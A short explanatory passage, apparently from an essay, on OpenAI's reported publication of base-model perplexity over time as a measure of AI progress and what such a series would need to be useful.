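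In December OpenAI proposed a new measure to help set the pace of development. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet for particular uses, and the better it predicts, the lower its perplexity. Perplexity is more like a carbon dioxide concentration than a pass mark is, because it is continuous and nobody has to grade it. At present OpenAI does the measuring. A series would need to use the same text throughout, kept out of the training data. It would also need separate evidence of what a given fall in perplexity enables a machine to do.
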